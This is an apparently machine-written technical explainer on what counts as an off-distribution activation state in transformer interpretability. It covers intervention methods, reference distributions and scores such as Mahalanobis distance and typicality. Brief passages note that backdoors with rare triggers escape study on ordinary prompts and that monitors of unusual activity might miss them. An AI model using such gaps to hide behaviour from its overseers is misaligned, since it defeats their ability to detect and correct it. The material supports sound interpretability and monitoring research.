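# What counts as an off-distribution activation state in model interpretability

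## Activation states and the distributions they come from

An off-distribution activation state is an internal state that a neural network would rarely or never enter while processing ordinary inputs. Strange inputs sometimes cause such states, but more often researchers create them deliberately by overwriting some of the network's internal values partway through its computation. They then let the network finish running and use the change in its output to infer what those values did in the undisturbed network. This inference can be wrong, because a network in a state it never otherwise occupies may behave in ways that have little to do with how it ordinarily works. It is hard to decide whether a given state is off-distribution, because the term doesn't specify which distribution is meant or how to measure departure from it.

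### From text to vectors

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, never the other way, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Leaving normalisation aside, the step from one layer to the next at a single token position is

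$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of attention, which depends on the vectors at this position and earlier ones, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of the feed-forward network, which takes $h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}$ as its input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out the same update in full.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space, and rotating the weight matrices that interact with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. This is one reason researchers tend to look for meaning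 in directions rather than in single coordinates. After the last layer, an unembedding step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation state is the vector that a network holds at a given layer and token position while it processes an input, or a set of such vectors. Because attention only reaches backwards, the vector at position $t$ depends on just the first $t$ tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reflects this in its notation, writing $h_t(x)$ for the state at position $t$ on input $x$. The definition includes sets because a vector can look ordinary on its own even when no text would produce it together with the vectors at other positions.

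### Three things called "the distribution"

On one fixed text, a network produces one fixed collection of vectors. Feed it texts drawn at random and the vectors become random too, though nothing in the network's own computation is. If the texts follow some distribution $D$, the probability that a layer-$\ell$ state lands in a region $A$ of the space is

$$Q_{D,\ell}(A) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h^{(\ell)}_t(x) \in A\right]$$

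with some rule for picking the position $t$. This is the activation distribution that $D$ induces. It changes with the texts, with the layer, and with the rule for positions.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two Llama models on a billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They recorded the residual stream at one middle layer (layer 7 of the smaller model, layer 15 of the larger) for every token except the marker that opens each document. Each recorded state is a vector with 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model. Using chat transcripts or layer 2 instead would have produced a different distribution. Depth alone makes a large difference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites findings that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer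 to layer, so a vector of ordinary length late in the network could be abnormally long near the start.

The other two distributions are distributions over text, and people mix them up constantly. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that expositions for machine-learning readers write the unknown law of the language, the observed frequencies of the corpus and the model's own probabilities all as $P$. The training data are a finite pile of passages. Taken literally as a distribution, they give every passage outside the pile a probability of zero, including nearly everything anyone will type into the model. The learned distribution is the one that the model encodes in its predictions. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

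$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1)\; P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\; P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1 x_2) \cdots P_\theta(x_n \mid x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{n-1})$$

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so the learned distribution leaves at least a sliver of probability on strings that no one has ever written. (There is a technical wrinkle. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) warns that some collections of next-token probabilities "leak" mass to infinite sequences and so fail to define a distribution over finite texts, although Aboulalaâ cites a proof that the usual model families escape this.)

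The learned distribution also differs from that of human writing. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compares a hundred long texts from each of four GPT models with Project Gutenberg books of matching length, measuring how passages of different lengths recur. The human texts showed a stable pattern on average, while the exponents fitted to the generated texts shifted with model size. The comparison covers only long texts, and a model's output also depends on the sampling method, so the result doesn't establish how large the gap is in general. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that activations from a model's own output will have the same distribution as activations from human text.

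The learned distribution covers texts, while the activation distribution covers vectors. They are connected because a final-layer state determines the next-token probabilities, which supply one factor in the product above. Calling a vector "improbable under the model" can confuse readers unless it's clear which distribution is meant.

### Five ways to alter a state

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome".

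Activation patching replaces all or part of a state with values recorded on another input. A researcher might save the vectors from "The Eiffel Tower is in", rerun a prompt about the Colosseum with one of its vectors replaced by a saved one, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that what the experiment can find depends on the prompt that supplies the saved vectors. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead would locate where the model tracks the language of the prompt. They add that patching results don't show how the model behaves on prompts outside the experiment.

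Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output with a supposedly neutral value, such as zero or the component's average over some dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that damages the model's performance least. If the model stops answering "Rome" when an attention head is ablated, the head presumably mattered to that answer. Zero is hard to call neutral, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), whose main experiments use zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

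Steering adds a vector, multiplied by some strength $\lambda$, to the states the model computes. The vector is commonly the average state over prompts with some property minus the average over prompts without it. For example, adding a "Paris minus Rome" vector might cause the model to output that the Colosseum is in France.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that approximates a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as Italian landmarks. Using an SAE becomes an intervention when a researcher puts the approximation back into the model, either as is, with any error it contains, or with one of the directions turned up or down.

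Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which subspace of the state to patch in order to change a single variable, here the city. In the linear version that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe, it trains an invertible matrix $W$ and builds the new state from a target run (the Colosseum) and a source run (the Eiffel Tower):

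$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left((I - D)\,W h^{\text{trg}} + D\,W h^{\text{src}}\right)$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros selects the coordinates to swap. Training adjusts $W$ until the swap makes the model give the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. This objective does not constrain $\hat{h}$ to stay close to states the model normally produces.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses one notation for such operations. It writes $\text{do}(v = v')$ for those that set a quantity to a fixed value, like patching and zero ablation, and uses a looser form for those that modify the existing value, like steering. Someone who sets a value can at least choose one that the model has produced before, whereas a shift can be of any size and its result depends on the starting state.

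### What an intervention takes for granted

Researchers interpret all of these experiments in much the same way. They alter a state, see the output change, and infer what that state ordinarily does. Grant and colleagues note that this inference assumes the states an intervention creates are "realistic for the target model", and that researchers often don't test this assumption. To show why it might be a concern, they cite patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to fifteen.

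Suppose the patched Colosseum run produces "Paris". The patched vector may have carried the landmark's identity, and the later layers then looked up its city as usual. Or the unusual vector may have activated a unit that stays silent on all ordinary text and raises the score for "Paris". Grant and colleagues call the second case a hidden pathway, and it can't be distinguished from the first by the output alone. A sensible-looking prediction doesn't settle the question, because the softmax turns any vector of scores into valid probabilities.

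Although the residual stream is additive, the architecture doesn't guarantee that the effect of a change will be easy to extrapolate from ordinary cases. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector $v$ at one layer also changes every later attention and feed-forward output, and does so non-linearly. Additive edits often work well anyway, but that is an empirical finding about particular models and edits.

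Early evidence on how much trouble this causes in practice is mixed. Grant and colleagues found that several popular methods move states away from the natural distribution, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in unmodified models relied on abnormal activity further downstream.

### What "off-distribution" leaves unsaid

An activation state is off-distribution if it is improbable or atypical relative to a reference distribution, the activation distribution that someone has chosen to represent "natural" activations. The same state can therefore be off-distribution relative to one reference but not another. For example, a state from the middle of a Python script is highly atypical compared with activations from prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in", but probably unremarkable compared with activations from web text in general.

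The measure matters just as much. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues that its interventions on the model Gemma 3 stay within the natural distribution, and it states both the comparison and the measures used. The altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals (cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths), and their lengths stayed within about 10% of the originals'. But 95% of the natural pairs used for comparison in the same experiment scored 0.997 or higher, so 0.99 would have been low, and the figure means little without that natural range.

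*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers, instead fits a Gaussian distribution to the states from prompts and responses the user supplies. It then flags any patched state whose Mahalanobis distance from the centre exceeds 2. Mahalanobis distance measures a step in each direction relative to the natural spread in that direction. A small push along a direction in which natural states hardly vary can therefore greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance while leaving the cosine near 1, so this test flags a state that the cosine test passes. A distance of 2 also means something quite different in one dimension than in 4,096, so the cut-off needs care too.

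Whether a state counts as off-distribution also depends on the noise level, the size of random perturbation below which differences between states are ignored. Any record of natural activations is a finite set of points, so with no tolerance, a new state from an ordinary sentence would count as off-distribution merely because it matched none of them. A small tolerance closes the gaps between recorded points, but a large enough one makes every state count as natural. Luo and colleagues make this choice explicitly when they repair steered states by adding noise and then removing it with a model trained on natural activations. Adding more noise lets the model move the state closer to natural activations but preserves less of the original edit.

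A state is reachable if some input text produces it exactly, however unlikely that text is. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard conditions different prompts almost surely give different final-position states, with exceptions for hand-built parameters and for models whose numbers have been coarsely rounded. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, built on that proof to argue that a steered state is almost surely unreachable, because prompts form a countable set and so produce only countably many points in a continuous space.

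The theorem requires an exact match, so a shift too small to affect any prediction makes a state unreachable, just as a large one does. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to reachable ones. By contrast, a page of random characters produces a state that is reachable by definition but may be very far from any state in a reference set built from ordinary prose.

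## Choosing the reference distribution

Researchers have compared altered states with those from ordinary prose, the prompts of a single task, one class of answers within a task, text that the model wrote itself, and conversations with real users. Different states count as natural under each of these references, so the choice of reference alone can determine whether a state is judged off-distribution.

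### Candidate references

The broadest common choice is a sample of pretraining text, the kind of text a model learns from in the first and longest stage of its training. Luo and colleagues used such web pages. With this reference, almost any competent human writing counts as natural, so it suits claims about a model's general behaviour better than claims about chatbots, which mostly process conversation.

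In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used two references to train SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models. For the base models, they used text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data. For the chat versions, they took user prompts from two public collections and had the matching Gemma model write the replies. They adapted the base models' SAEs to the chat versions instead of training new ones, citing earlier evidence that most of the learned directions carry over. Luo and colleagues also found that a reference for a base model can still work for its chat version. When they reconstructed states with their model of natural activations and put the results back, the prediction loss rose by 0.051 in the base Llama model and 0.086 in its chat version. But they tested both on web text, so this is little evidence about what happens when the text changes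 too.

If the reference distribution is real user traffic, whatever people type counts as natural, including typos, pasted documents and attempts to trick the model. This reference goes out of date as users change. It also depends on who writes the replies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that replies from a different model moved a chat model's average states into a nearly orthogonal subspace, even with the chat format unchanged.

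A model's own text is the most literal sample of its learned distribution. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had models generate text from only a start-of-sequence token, because outside text may contain material a model never learned to handle. They trained SAEs on the resulting states, then retrained from a different random seed and measured how many directions reappeared. For Pythia 2.8B, a small base model, 29% reappeared with its own text, compared with 13% to 22% with three datasets of instructions and answers, and 23% with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on the same data.

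Cho and colleagues found that in four of the five models they compared, SAEs trained on the model's own text were less reproducible than those trained on either of two web datasets. They suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models learned. Reproducibility is only indirect evidence that the training data is representative, because a dictionary of directions can be stable even if it was learned from unrepresentative activation states.

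Narrower references come from a single task. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compared its altered states with natural ones at the same token positions across 3,000 trials of its own task. *reward-lens* computes a reliability score using prompts the user supplies as the reference, so different prompts could produce a different score for the same patch. A flagged component lowers the score if patching it changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference, and a score below 0.7 triggers a warning.

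A fixed similarity threshold can't replace a reference distribution. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) blends the activations from a prompt with those from the same prompt with the gender reversed. It treats a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984, together with a small KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), as confirmation that the blend stays on the manifold. A similarity of 0.9984 would be unremarkable by the standard of the verbal-confidence experiments, but a large departure in a model whose natural pairs never fell below 0.9999.

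### Layer, position and the first token

After choosing the texts, a researcher must choose which vectors to keep. Vector lengths differ so much between layers, and between sites within a layer, that McDougall and colleagues rescale each site separately. A reference that pooled the layers without rescaling would mostly describe the layers with the longest vectors.

The first token is a particular problem because its activations can be far larger than those of other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, in which a few coordinates take values orders of magnitude above the usual range at a small number of tokens, typically the first one and some delimiters. In Llama 2 7B, which the paper divides into 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, block 4 adds the spike and block 62 cancels it. Between those blocks, the affected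 states are nearly the same whatever the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports amplification to hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens. The gap depends on the architecture. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that first-token vectors in standard GPT-2 models are close to ten times as long as the others, but that the difference largely disappears in versions without LayerNorm.

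Even one token with an extreme activation per text can ruin a reference distribution pooled across positions. If texts are 512 tokens long and a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere except at the first token, where it is always 1,000, pooling all positions raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 44. An edited value of 20 is then less than half a standard deviation from the pooled mean, even though it is 20 standard deviations from the mean of the other tokens.

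Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the first position, but a state that occurs in every run then looks highly unnatural. The exclusion works only if nobody applies the reference to that position. Long texts raise a similar issue because they cut documents off at 2,048 tokens, so their reference contains no states from later positions.

### Pooled, conditional and joint references

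A pooled reference mixes states from all contexts, while a conditional reference includes only states from one kind of context. A joint reference describes sets of states that occur together, such as the vectors at every position in a run.

Suppose that one coordinate $z$ of an activation state follows a normal distribution with mean −5 and standard deviation 1 in context A, and one with mean +5 and standard deviation 1 in context B. If the two contexts are equally common, the pooled density is

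$$p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,-5,\,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,+5,\,1)$$

If we set the coordinate to +5 during a run in context A, the value is among the most ordinary in the pool, since half of all natural values cluster around it. Given context A, however, it is 10 standard deviations from the mean and would essentially never occur naturally.

The value 0 also looks natural in the pool if we count standard deviations from the pooled mean. It is exactly at that mean, while the typical values −5 and +5 are about one pooled standard deviation ($\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1) away. Yet 0 is 5 within-context standard deviations from the mean of either context, and the pooled density there is about 134,000 times lower than at +5. Describing the pool as two clusters would let us detect the 0, but no description of the pool would let us detect a +5 in the wrong context, because pooling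 removes the information about context.

Conditioning on too much context makes the off-distribution label uninformative. If we condition on the entire text, the only natural state at each layer and position is the one the network computed, so every intervention counts as a departure. A useful context has to be broader than one text and narrower than all texts, such as "prompts about landmarks", and choosing its width is a judgement. That choice matters a great deal in activation patching, which deliberately puts values from one context into another.

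A vector that is ordinary on its own can clash with the states around it. Suppose the example now has two positions in the same text, both near −5 in context A and both near +5 in context B. Patching the second position of an A text with a value from a B text gives the pair (−5, +5). Each value is common in the pool, but the pair essentially never occurs. A conditional reference detects the mismatch if someone has labelled the text as A. A joint reference needs no label because the context can be inferred from the unpatched position. In the Colosseum prompt, a patched final position might hold an ordinary Eiffel Tower state while earlier positions still hold states for "Colosseum", which later attention layers can read.

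*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that models are sensitive to such mismatches. The experimenters put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. When they also added a vector representing "bread" to the activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The experiment shows that the output depends on whether states at different positions agree, but it doesn't compare a natural run with an unnatural one, because the added vector is itself artificial.

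The same applies across layers. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues that methods which fit an edit to each layer separately don't account for how a change in one layer affects the next, and so cause distributional shifts that make the model less useful. Its method, LinEAS, fits the edits at all depths together and can steer effectively with as few as 32 unpaired examples. That may be enough examples to find a direction that works, but they provide very little information about which combinations of states are rare.

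Coordinates within a single vector can also be mismatched. Grant and colleagues describe a vector with two parts that vary together, so that replacing one part gives a combination that never occurs in natural states. Luo and colleagues' model of activations could in principle detect this, because it covers the whole vector. It can't detect a mismatch between tokens, because it treats each token's state independently and without information about context, a limitation they acknowledge.

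### One class and its support

Grant and colleagues define divergence with a conditional reference, where the condition is the class that an intervention aims for. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the support of the natural states at a layer, meaning roughly the region where such states can occur, and $\mathcal{S}_K$ the support for inputs of class $K$. An altered state $\hat{h}_{\to K}$, intended to belong to class $K$, is divergent if

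$$\hat{h}_{\to K} \notin \mathcal{S}_K$$

Suppose a researcher patches the Colosseum prompt to make the model treat the landmark as one in Paris, but the resulting state matches a natural state for a landmark in London. That state is inside $\mathcal{S}$ but outside $\mathcal{S}_{\text{Paris}}$, so it is divergent even though the model often produces it. The definition therefore tests both whether the state is natural and whether the intervention produced the intended kind of state.

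The strict definition, based on support, is also awkward to apply literally because it rules out either nothing or nearly everything. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so in the two-context example the support for context A is the whole number line, which includes +5 even though it is 10 standard deviations from the mean. Prompts of limited length, however, produce only a finite set of points, and almost any edit will miss all of them.

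Finite samples make this worse, because they can show that natural states occur in a region but not that they never do. If a region has probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$. Grant and colleagues compared DAS states with 1,000 natural vectors and SAE reconstructions with 2,000, so unseen regions could have probabilities of up to 0.3% and 0.15% respectively. Their test of adding mean differences used 100 contexts at four token positions. Positions in the same context are unlikely to be independent, so the cautious limit there is 3%. Even a region with a probability of 0.1% would come up about a thousand times in a million tokens. These limits restrict what can be inferred from such samples about any single state, but they don't undermine the finding that the altered states differ from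 natural ones as a group, for which Grant and colleagues also compared natural states with other natural states.

Larger samples still leave some error. Luo and colleagues compared natural states from their training and validation sets using the Fréchet distance, which here measures the difference in mean and spread. Although both sets came from the same source, the distance was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model and 2.60 for the larger one. A score for artificial states means little without comparing it to this distance between natural sets.

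Grant and colleagues offer two ways to fill the gaps between samples. One is the convex hull of the class, which contains every weighted average of its natural states. When those states form separate clusters, the hull also includes the space between them. In the two-context example, the hull of the pooled values includes 0, which neither context produces. The other method fits a flat surface through the class's natural states that are closest to the altered state, then measures the altered state's distance from that surface. Both methods depend on an assumption about what lies between the recorded points.

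### A definition based on the network

All the reference distributions so far start from a set of texts. In an online discussion of steering vectors, one commenter instead proposed a meaning of "on-manifold" based on an analogy with an ordinary computer program. Some of the program's code runs, and other code would run only if someone tampered with the program's state. To explain an output, we need only the code that ran. Similarly, an intervention on a neural network stays on-manifold if it works through the computation already taking place.

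The proposal was a reply to another commenter, who asked how anyone could be sure of being on the manifold and pointed out that small datasets give a poor picture of later layers, where activity may be sparse. What people type also changes with current events. Some prompts written to attack a model are off-distribution in a sense, but they are real inputs that researchers shouldn't ignore.

The first commenter largely agreed that estimating a manifold from data is unreliable, but had no working alternative. A network has no agreed division into parts, so it is unclear what it would mean for a given part to "run". The commenter considered allowing changes only along directions that a prompt's own activations already span, but gave up the idea because such changes could still exaggerate a feature or put information in an unnatural place.

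If we call a unit dormant, we also have to say on which inputs. The hidden pathways of Grant and colleagues are dormant on the natural support, so defining them still requires a reference distribution. The network-based definition avoids this requirement only when applied to one input at a time. The commenter still expected the two meanings to be related, because the training data shaped the network's workings.

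The commenter also accepted that staying on-manifold isn't always important, and mentioned backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a rare trigger. The mechanism behind a backdoor is inactive on almost all prompts, so researchers who study only those prompts could describe the model's computation on them perfectly and never find the backdoor.

### Three test cases

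The table applies each definition to three unedited prompts, with some tolerance for small differences. The first prompt states that a museum that opened last week is in Rome, then asks where it is. The second is in a language that makes up one in every 100,000 tokens of web text. The third sets a task that is new to the model, such as sorting landmarks by a rule the user has just invented. The verdicts follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

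| What counts as natural | New fact | Rare language | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| States from pretraining text | Probably natural | Natural, if the sample is large | Probably natural, if similar tasks appear online |
| States from one task's prompts | Natural, if it fits the template | Off-distribution | Off-distribution |
| States from one class in a task | Inside the support, but perhaps not the sample | Off-distribution, if the class covers only English | Undefined |
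| States from the model's own text | Probably natural | Often missing | Often missing |
| States from user traffic | Probably natural | Depends on the users | Probably natural |
| Computation that actually runs | Natural | Natural | Natural |

The new fact combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way, so a pooled reference is likely to accept it. The result is less clear with a class-conditional reference. If the class is all prompts about things in Rome, prompts about the museum belong to it by definition, but a sample recorded last month can't contain any.

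Whether the reference includes the rare language depends mostly on sample size. A billion tokens of web text would include about 10,000 tokens of it, while a reference of 1,000 vectors would almost certainly include none. Text generated by the model itself can leave out even more. The 121 million tokens that Cho and colleagues generated with Gemma 2B did not include 6.6% of the model's vocabulary, or roughly 17,000 distinct tokens. Text generated with GPT-2 Small left out only 0.2% of that model's much smaller vocabulary.

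A conditional reference isn't available for a new task, because nobody has recorded activation states from that context or divided its answers into classes. A researcher therefore has to use a broader reference or collect new prompts.

Nobody tampered with the network in any of these cases, so the model produced each state by itself. If a data-based reference rejects one of these states and a researcher discards it as an artefact, they lose real evidence. The network-based definition avoids that mistake by accepting every unedited run. But it also accepts a run with a backdoor's trigger in the prompt, which someone monitoring a model for unusual activity would want to catch.

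## Distance, density and typicality

Once researchers have chosen a reference distribution, they need a score for how far a state departs from it. The usual scores can give conflicting results for the same state, and several of them rate states that essentially never occur as the closest to the distribution.

### Scores for a single state

Suppose the reference is a set of recorded states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in $d$ dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The simplest score for a new state $h$ is its Euclidean distance from the mean, $\lVert h - \mu \rVert$. If the mean is zero, this is the vector's length, or Euclidean norm. Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, so it ignores how the coordinates vary together.

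For example, take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Natural states then lie close to the line on which the two coordinates are equal. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have length 2.83, but (2, 2) is on that line and (2, −2) is nowhere near it. Mahalanobis distance picks up the difference because it divides by the natural spread in each direction:

$$D_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

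The variance is 1.99 along the line and 0.01 across it. Both points have a squared length of 8, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/1.99 ≈ 4.0 for the point along the line and 8/0.01 = 800 for the point across it. The distances are therefore about 2.0 and 28.3.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use this distance to decide how strongly to steer a model. They accept a state if its distance is below the 95th percentile of distances for prompts on which the model already behaves as desired. Before measuring distances, they reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They argue that in very many dimensions, distances become less informative and estimating a density takes too many samples.

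But PCA can also discard the evidence that a state is unusual. In the two-coordinate example, the line holds 99.5% of the variance. If we keep only that direction, (2, −2) projects exactly onto the mean and looks natural. Vogels and colleagues expect the reduced space to preserve the difference between prompts with and without the behaviour if that difference dominates the other variation. Preserving it wouldn't help them notice damage in a direction they had dropped.

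The local-PCA residual measures what such a projection throws away. It is one form of the flat-surface test that Grant and colleagues use, in which the surface around each reference state $h_i$ keeps enough directions to explain at least 95% of the local variance. If $P_i$ is the projection onto those directions, the residual is

$$D_{\text{PCA}}(h) = \min_i \lVert (I - P_i)(h - h_i) \rVert$$

This score doesn't measure distance along the surface, so a state can be far beyond every recorded one and still have a residual of zero. Grant and colleagues describe the score as using the nearest reference state, but the formula takes the minimum over all reference states, which makes the problem worse. If natural states form a circle, every point outside it is on some tangent line, so with enough reference states the formula gives nearly zero for every such point.

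Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about flat surfaces. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, averages the distance to the $k$ closest states in a bank recorded during normal decoding:

$$D_k(h) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert h - h_{(j)} \rVert$$

The nearest-neighbour test sets its threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the reference states exceed it. This fixes the false-alarm rate on the reference states but does not show how many unnatural states the test catches. Each reference state also counts as its own neighbour, at distance zero, so the threshold will be too low unless the calculation leaves that match out. Because the distance is Euclidean, a small but very abnormal step in a low-variance direction may barely change the score.

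The last common score is the logarithm of an estimated probability density. Grant and colleagues estimate the density by placing a Gaussian bump on every reference state. With $b$ as the width of the bumps, and leaving out a constant, the score is

$$\log \hat{p}(h) = \log \left( \frac{1}{n b^{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left[-\frac{\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}{2b^2}\right] \right)$$

In high dimensions the closest few states usually dominate this sum, so the score behaves much like nearest-neighbour distance, and it depends heavily on $b$. If we assume that the whole reference follows one Gaussian, the log-density is a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}D_M(h)^2$, so it ranks states exactly as Mahalanobis distance does and, like that distance, misses the gaps between clusters.

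The table compares these scores in the two-coordinate example and adds a third point far out along the line. The residual comes from one line fitted to the whole reference, the log-density assumes a Gaussian, and the nearest-neighbour figures are approximate for 1,000 reference states with $k = 1$.

| Score | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | (20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 28.3 |
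| Mahalanobis distance | 2.0 | 28.3 | 20.1 |
| Residual from the fitted line | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.04 | 2.6 | 24 |
| Log-density, relative to the mean | −2 | −400 | −201 |

The point (2, −2) is the most abnormal by Mahalanobis distance and log-density, but (20, 20) is the most abnormal by nearest-neighbour distance. The residual is the same for (20, 20) and (2, 2).

### The most probable point is not a typical one

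A density is probability per unit of volume. The difference between density and probability rarely causes problems in two dimensions, but in a high-dimensional residual stream it can change whether an activation counts as off-distribution.

A standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, the width of the smaller Llama model that Luo and colleagues studied, has mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. A sample's squared length is the sum of 2,048 squared coordinates, so it averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. The length is therefore about 45.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which means that nearly all samples lie in a thin shell.

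The density is highest at the mean, where the length is zero. Log-density falls by half the squared length, so it is about 1,024 nats higher at the mean than at a typical sample (a nat is a unit of logarithm to base $e$, so the density is $e^{1024}$ times higher). But samples almost never fall near the mean. Halving the usual distance from the mean raises the density by a factor of about $10^{333}$ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell at that distance by a factor of about $10^{616}$, so the probability of a sample falling within half the usual distance is less than $10^{-280}$.

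The region that holds nearly all the probability is the typical set. In the version that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply to single points, a state belongs to it if

$$\left| -\log p(h) - H(p) \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over samples, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, this becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\left|d - \lVert h-\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2\right| \le \epsilon$, which describes the shell. The test rejects states whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low.

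Their motivation came from image models. Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet never produced house numbers when sampled. A model of clothing images gave an all-black picture the highest density of any input tested, but it never generated one either.

Distance scores can be wrong in the same way. Two independent samples from the 2,048-dimensional Gaussian are about 64 apart. Even with 50,000 reference states, the nearest one to a new sample is typically about 60 away, but the nearest one to the mean is only about 42 away. The mean therefore scores as more natural than nearly any real sample on nearest-neighbour distance. An upper limit on Mahalanobis distance has the same flaw, since the mean scores zero. This matters for mean ablation, which replaces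 activations with their average. A fixed limit can also be too strict. The Mahalanobis cut-off of 2 mentioned earlier would reject practically every sample here.

Real activations do not follow a standard Gaussian, and their Euclidean distances from the mean concentrate less if a few directions hold most of the variance. But if natural states follow any Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix, their Mahalanobis distances concentrate around $\sqrt{d}$, as Euclidean distances do for a standard Gaussian.

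The typicality test also misses some unusual vectors, because a score that adds up all 2,048 coordinates can't distinguish one enormous departure from many ordinary ones. If we take an average sample from this Gaussian and add 10 to one coordinate, that coordinate moves by 10 standard deviations, but the length rises only from about 45.3 to 46.3, which is still below the 95th percentile of natural lengths. In the extreme case, a vector with 45.3 in one coordinate and zeros everywhere else is at the centre of the typical shell. A test of that one coordinate would detect it.

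Nalisnick and colleagues point out a related weakness in the batch version of their test, which compares the average log-density of several inputs with the entropy. The test can't reliably detect a different distribution whose typical set lies inside that of the reference. It is also unclear how far the shell picture extends. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) says that the typical set is hard to generalise beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, while keeping the same concentration of probability. It considers a proposal to fit a model that converts the data into a simple distribution, then test for typicality there.

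### Scores for a whole sample

Some experiments ask whether an intervention's states differ from natural ones as a group. Earth mover's distance treats the two samples as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. For natural states $h_i$ and altered states $\hat{h}_j$, it is

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_j \rVert$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total moved between $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_j$, and the shares must account for the whole of both piles. Grant and colleagues compute a fast approximation in the full activation space and compare it with the distance between two sets of natural states.

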